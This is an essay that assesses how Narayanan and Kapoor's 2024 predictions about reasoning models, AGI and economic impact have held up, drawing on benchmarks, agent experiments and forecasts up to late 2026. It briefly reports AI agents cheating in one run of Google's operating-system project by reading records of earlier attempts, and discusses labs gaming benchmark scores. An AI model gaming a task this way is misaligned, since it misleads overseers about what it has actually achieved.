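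They suggested two causes, both of which looked fixable. Scaffold designers had written their prompts for ordinary models, and reasoning models needed different ones. Also, as far as they knew, developers had not yet used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models in settings where the models could run code or search the web and see the results.

A year later, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The Princeton team had reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and it scored 78%. Carlini also found that some answers had lost marks over tiny rounding differences and that some questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and dropped one task because a dataset had disappeared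 from the web. The score rose to 95%, with two failures. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so few got far enough to expose these grading errors.

Very little of this is evidence about reasoning. Opus 4.5 did better with a different scaffold, but the model was the same and the bill fell from more than $150 to $87, so the improvement did not come from using more computation. The correction from 78% to 95% involved no change to the agent.

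The team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, allows a few comparisons between more and less reasoning. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with or without the high reasoning setting. Opus 4.1 scored 51% without it and 42% with it. OpenAI's o3 scored 24%, below the company's non-reasoning GPT-4.1 at 33%. But o4-mini's best score rose from 18% at low reasoning to 36% at high. These comparisons are weak evidence because most models ran once on 45 tasks, and the high setting gave Claude models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning.

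This episode fits the 2024 diagnosis better than it fits any general claim about reasoning. Kapoor was unsure why Claude Code helped so much. He suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with its scaffold, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have begun to hold stronger models back. These resemble the essay's two causes, which were training with tools and the use of prompts written for older models. Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold alone can't explain the jump.

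### Did millions of tokens ever help?

Narayanan and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that it "remains to be seen" whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real-world problem. Two days later, the o3 preview used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle on ARC-AGI. But ARC-AGI is a test rather than a real-world problem, and people solve its puzzles for $5 each.

In May 2026, Google described a more practical example in which 93 subagents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash built a basic operating system that could run the video game Doom (Google, 2026). They made 15,314 calls to the model and used 2.6 billion tokens, which would have cost a customer $916.92. The token total includes text the agents read, much of it from a cache, while the essay was about tokens a model generates. Even so, at a few hundred generated tokens per call, the agents would have generated several million.

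Google said that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor, with three co-authors, responded within days in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, by Google's account, and that Google had not defined what counted as human help. In an earlier run, the agents had cheated by reading the records of previous attempts.

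The more serious problem was that the agents may have copied existing code. Simple operating systems are common student projects with plenty of public code, and Google reported no check for copied material. It also did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody else could check. The run is therefore poor evidence that billions of tokens can produce something new. The critics still accepted that it added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, and it is reasonable evidence of that.

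OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is much stronger evidence. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that it can. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI said the computation cost millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

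The run would have stayed under a million tokens only if each agent had written fewer than 100 tokens in 88 hours, so it must have used far more than the amount Narayanan and Kapoor doubted would help. A strict test would run the same model with a hundredth as many agents to see whether it failed, but it is hard to believe a short answer would have been enough.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have questioned whether Buckmaster's drafts, which had passed through OpenAI's coding tool, influenced the model. OpenAI denies having seen their work, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If the method came from the drafts, the result would be less impressive, but the agents would still have had to turn that method into a complete proof.

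The proof fits the verifier argument well. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a proof checker, after a further 17 hours of work. Because Lean rejects wrong proofs, the large search could not make the final result less reliable. An equally large search filtered by ordinary unit tests would not have given that assurance.

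### Where reasoning helped less

The early results for o1 were uneven, as predicted in claim 8. It scored much higher than GPT-4o on exams in mathematics and physics and on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It improved less in biology and econometrics and hardly at all in English, and it did not seem to write better.

According to the December essay, a model can't work out by reasoning idioms it never learned, and the same limit probably applies to vision. If a model misreads a picture, it reasons from wrong facts, so reasoning for longer is unlikely to help much.

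Progress in writing and translation is harder to judge. When work is hard to score, it is hard both to train a model on it and to measure improvement, so small measured gains in writing could partly reflect poor measurement. METR has begun to test work that requires judgment and found models weaker at it than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The prediction that gains would be uneven has come true so far, though the evidence is much better for the large gains in mathematics and code than for the small ones elsewhere.

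### Do the scores only show what labs train for?

A sceptic could reply that benchmark scores rose because labs trained for the benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* makes this argument about METR's time horizons. At the time, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that separated the best models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which OpenAI had openly targeted. A lab could buy similar exercises from data vendors and train on them, and would have commercial reasons to do so even if it ignored METR.

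This is a good objection to the o3 preview's ARC-AGI score and a reason for caution about FrontierMath. It is a weaker objection to METR's later results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. It can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, because nobody had a solution for labs to train on.

The objection also describes the method in claim 4. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a unit test or an exact answer determines whether the model succeeded, as the rules of Go determined who won in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. But a Go program's opponent improves along with it, so the problems get harder automatically, whereas a lab has to keep finding harder problems for its model.

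Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but labs find it harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America reports. Most domains still haven't seen large gains, so by that count claim 4 has been correct so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor's December 2024 essay was too pessimistic about code and mathematics. They compared the new enthusiasm for reinforcement learning with an earlier wave, about ten years before, that faded when methods that had mastered Atari games did not work on much else, and they saw similar limitations this time. But code and mathematics are far more useful than Atari, and the gains in both have not faded.

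## What do the authors say now, and have they changed their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have retracted the 2024 essays or scored them claim by claim. They now expect AI to keep improving, and since 2025 they have written less about whether it will and more about how slowly those improvements will change the economy. They openly corrected one view about adoption but did not announce the change in their views on capability.

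### From capability to impact

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that its transformative effects would take decades. They argued that new methods, the products that use them and adoption by organisations move at different speeds, so better models do little to speed up adoption. This repeated claim 9 at much greater length, and it made the dispute over scaling less important to them.

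The change was clearest after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The model disappointed many people, and interest in the normal-technology view surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood the view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow impacts "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because even rapid advances take a long time to spread. For the same reason, an immediate breakthrough should not make anyone doubt the view.

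Narayanan and Kapoor plainly admitted one error in the guide. They had attributed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but wrote that "we were wrong". People used to get a new technology gradually, as prices fell, and had time to learn how to use it. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still thought adoption itself was slow. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology.

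They also changed their view of forecasting, without saying so. In June 2024, they had called trend extrapolation "baseless speculation". The guide describes technical progress as "more predictable than AI's social impacts" and calls a 2021 forecast of the technology by Daniel Kokotajlo "eerily accurate". Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since technical progress could be more predictable than social impacts and still be hard to predict, but it is hard to see how a baseless method could have worked so well.

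In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor considered it impossible to predict whether progress would slow down. In July 2026, Narayanan told the ICML machine-learning conference, "We're not AI skeptics", and said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research (text in *What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research group called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and wrote that they now expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". Narayanan and Kapoor haven't explained why they changed their minds.

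One of their collaborators was more open about changing views. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) listed several changes, including finding serious disruption to the labour force more plausible and thinking AI more likely to automate research.

### What they predicted with their opponents

Some of their most specific predictions come from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), an essay they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. It set out what both sides expected over the next few years and defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

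Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, by 2027 or 2028. Scores on that test have since risen so quickly that the prediction looks reasonable. They also wrote in Asterisk that they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, but that is too weak to judge right or wrong.

Two other predictions have held up poorly. Both sides thought AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that teams of agents could do so on certain kinds of tasks. Both sides also expected AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. People chose the problem, and the origin of the method is in dispute, but the proof is much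 closer to independent discovery than the prediction suggested. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were still underestimating what AI could do, and so were some of the people best known for expecting fast progress.

### Agents attempt open-ended research

Their newest evidence of what AI can't do comes from two "shadow evaluations". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

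One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus additional computing power for experiments.

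The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments and methods in the personas paper "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and needed human help with only one software bug. Eleven collaborators had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

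The agents' judgment was much worse. They began with ideas that both reviewers found reasonable, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and spent the remaining days defending a negative result. Each agent had a second AI review its drafts, and the AI reviewer never accepted one. It often raised objections that the human reviewers later repeated, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

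Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent mismanaged its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The failures therefore don't seem specific to Claude or OpenClaw.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach, but bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the agents' own AI reviewer agreed with them. A fairer test would mix AI-written papers with human ones and not tell the reviewers which were which. The agents also had to hand in a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team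 are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

Their conclusion extends claim 8, the December 2024 forecast of uneven gains. The STABL announcement describes "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The shadow evaluations are evidence of a gap, but they can't show that it is growing, because nobody ran the same test on earlier generations of models. In trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, so reasoning does seem to help with open-ended work.

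Research may also become easier to verify. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI reviewer could reliably judge research, developers could use its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. They don't know whether their AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### More accurate but not much more reliable

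Agents can also be hard to use on tasks they often get right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using one benchmark of general assistant tasks, such as web research, and one of simulated customer service.

They wanted to separate reliability from accuracy. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both are 70% accurate, but a company could safely automate some of its work with only the first. One of the study's twelve measures reflects this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1, because its p is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0.16.

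Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but Narayanan said in the ICML keynote that reliability rose by only "five or ten percentage points". Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the assistant tasks.

This is partly due to how Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three measures of robustness, which left little room to improve. The score also falls when an agent takes different steps to the same correct answer, which many users wouldn't mind. It leaves out safety, although the newest models broke rules much less often. Even so, consistency remained low, which matters to a business that wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point in 2024 with their example of the food delivery app.

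### AGI

After OpenAI released o3, Narayanan and Kapoor came close to giving up claim 5. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they imagined a system with the same architecture as o3 that was much better at finding information and running code. Building it would take no scientific breakthroughs, "only engineering improvements and further training". They said this system would "arguably" be AGI, although it would probably fail at many real-world tasks and could not learn new skills without further training.

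This is hard to reconcile with "virtually no chance" if scaling is read broadly. They avoid a contradiction by using a weaker definition of AGI. Many definitions require only that AI outperform humans at a wide variety of tasks, whereas the June 2024 essay's definition covers every economically valuable job. They have not changed their minds about strong AGI. In the common-ground essay, they still thought labs wouldn't build it by scaling language models, because it would require feedback from the real world.

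In a 2026 keynote, Narayanan defined AGI differently again, as AI that will transform the economy once people have removed the obstacles to using it, even if models stop improving. He accepts that AGI in this sense is already here. He expects removing the obstacles, which include unreliability and regulation, to take decades.

Claim 5 can't be scored on the narrow reading because nothing likely to happen by now could have refuted it. On the broad reading, it is too early to say. No system can yet do every valuable job as well as any human, but almost 13 months remain before the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's date.

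Several forecasters now expect something close to what Aschenbrenner predicted. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to Digg, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

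These are only forecasts, and such forecasts have changed a lot. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028. By November 2025, it was 2030, and two co-authors had moved from 2031 to 2033 and 2035. The group's newest estimates are sharply earlier again, and they are hard to reconcile with the common-ground essay's forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

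### Jobs and growth

Claim 9, that capability is only weakly linked to impact, has held up better. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) examined the normal-technology view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, cite the figures that led Thompson to accept the economic part of that view. GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

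Narayanan's keynote gives examples from radiology, translation and software. Employment of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would almost disappear within five years. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost ten years ago. In software, coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. Engineers also have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and Narayanan argues that AI has not reduced those parts of the job.

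Claim 9 has come true so far for the economy as a whole. If it were wrong, the rapid growth in METR's time horizons since early 2025 should have brought a comparable jump in output or employment, but the figures Narayanan and Kapoor cite up to mid-2026 show no such jump. National averages could still hide smaller effects, and it is too early to judge the prediction that products would take "a decade or more" to make full use of 2024's capabilities.

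However, the claim was too broad in what it said about social impact. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their argument that economic change will be slow therefore doesn't apply to misuse, where they rely on society's ability to build better defences.

### AI research as the exception

The strongest evidence against claim 9 comes from AI companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

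In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. But The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may differ less than their reports suggest.

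Narayanan and Kapoor's response to claims of this kind is Amdahl's law, which they discuss in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If AI makes a share s of the work 100 times faster and the rest continues at the old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/100)

Research goes about twice as fast if s is 50% and about nine times as fast if s is 90%. A doubling at Anthropic therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human judgment still limits progress, but that limit would matter much less if AI took over most of the remaining work. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the fastest progress.

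In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics at the AI Futures Project had already argued that AI labs would be an exception to slow adoption. They wrote that fast adoption by the most aggressive users matters more than slow adoption by hospitals and courts. AI labs face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If those models sped up AI research enough, the resulting systems could help overcome the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. The critics called this "our key point of disagreement" and complained that Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as a side issue. In effect, they accused the pair of focusing on slow institutions instead of how capable AI would become.

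In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they should have said more about AI improving itself. They still denied that the dispute depended on it, because many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. Clinical trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years however quickly AI finds a drug. But they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself.

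The accusation is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the point about slow adoption (claim 9) in December 2024. But they have since moved closer to their critics on what deserves study. The first question on STABL's research agenda is now how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, and in his keynote Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which self-improvement might cause. Evidence like METR's could therefore change their minds, but another record benchmark score probably would not.
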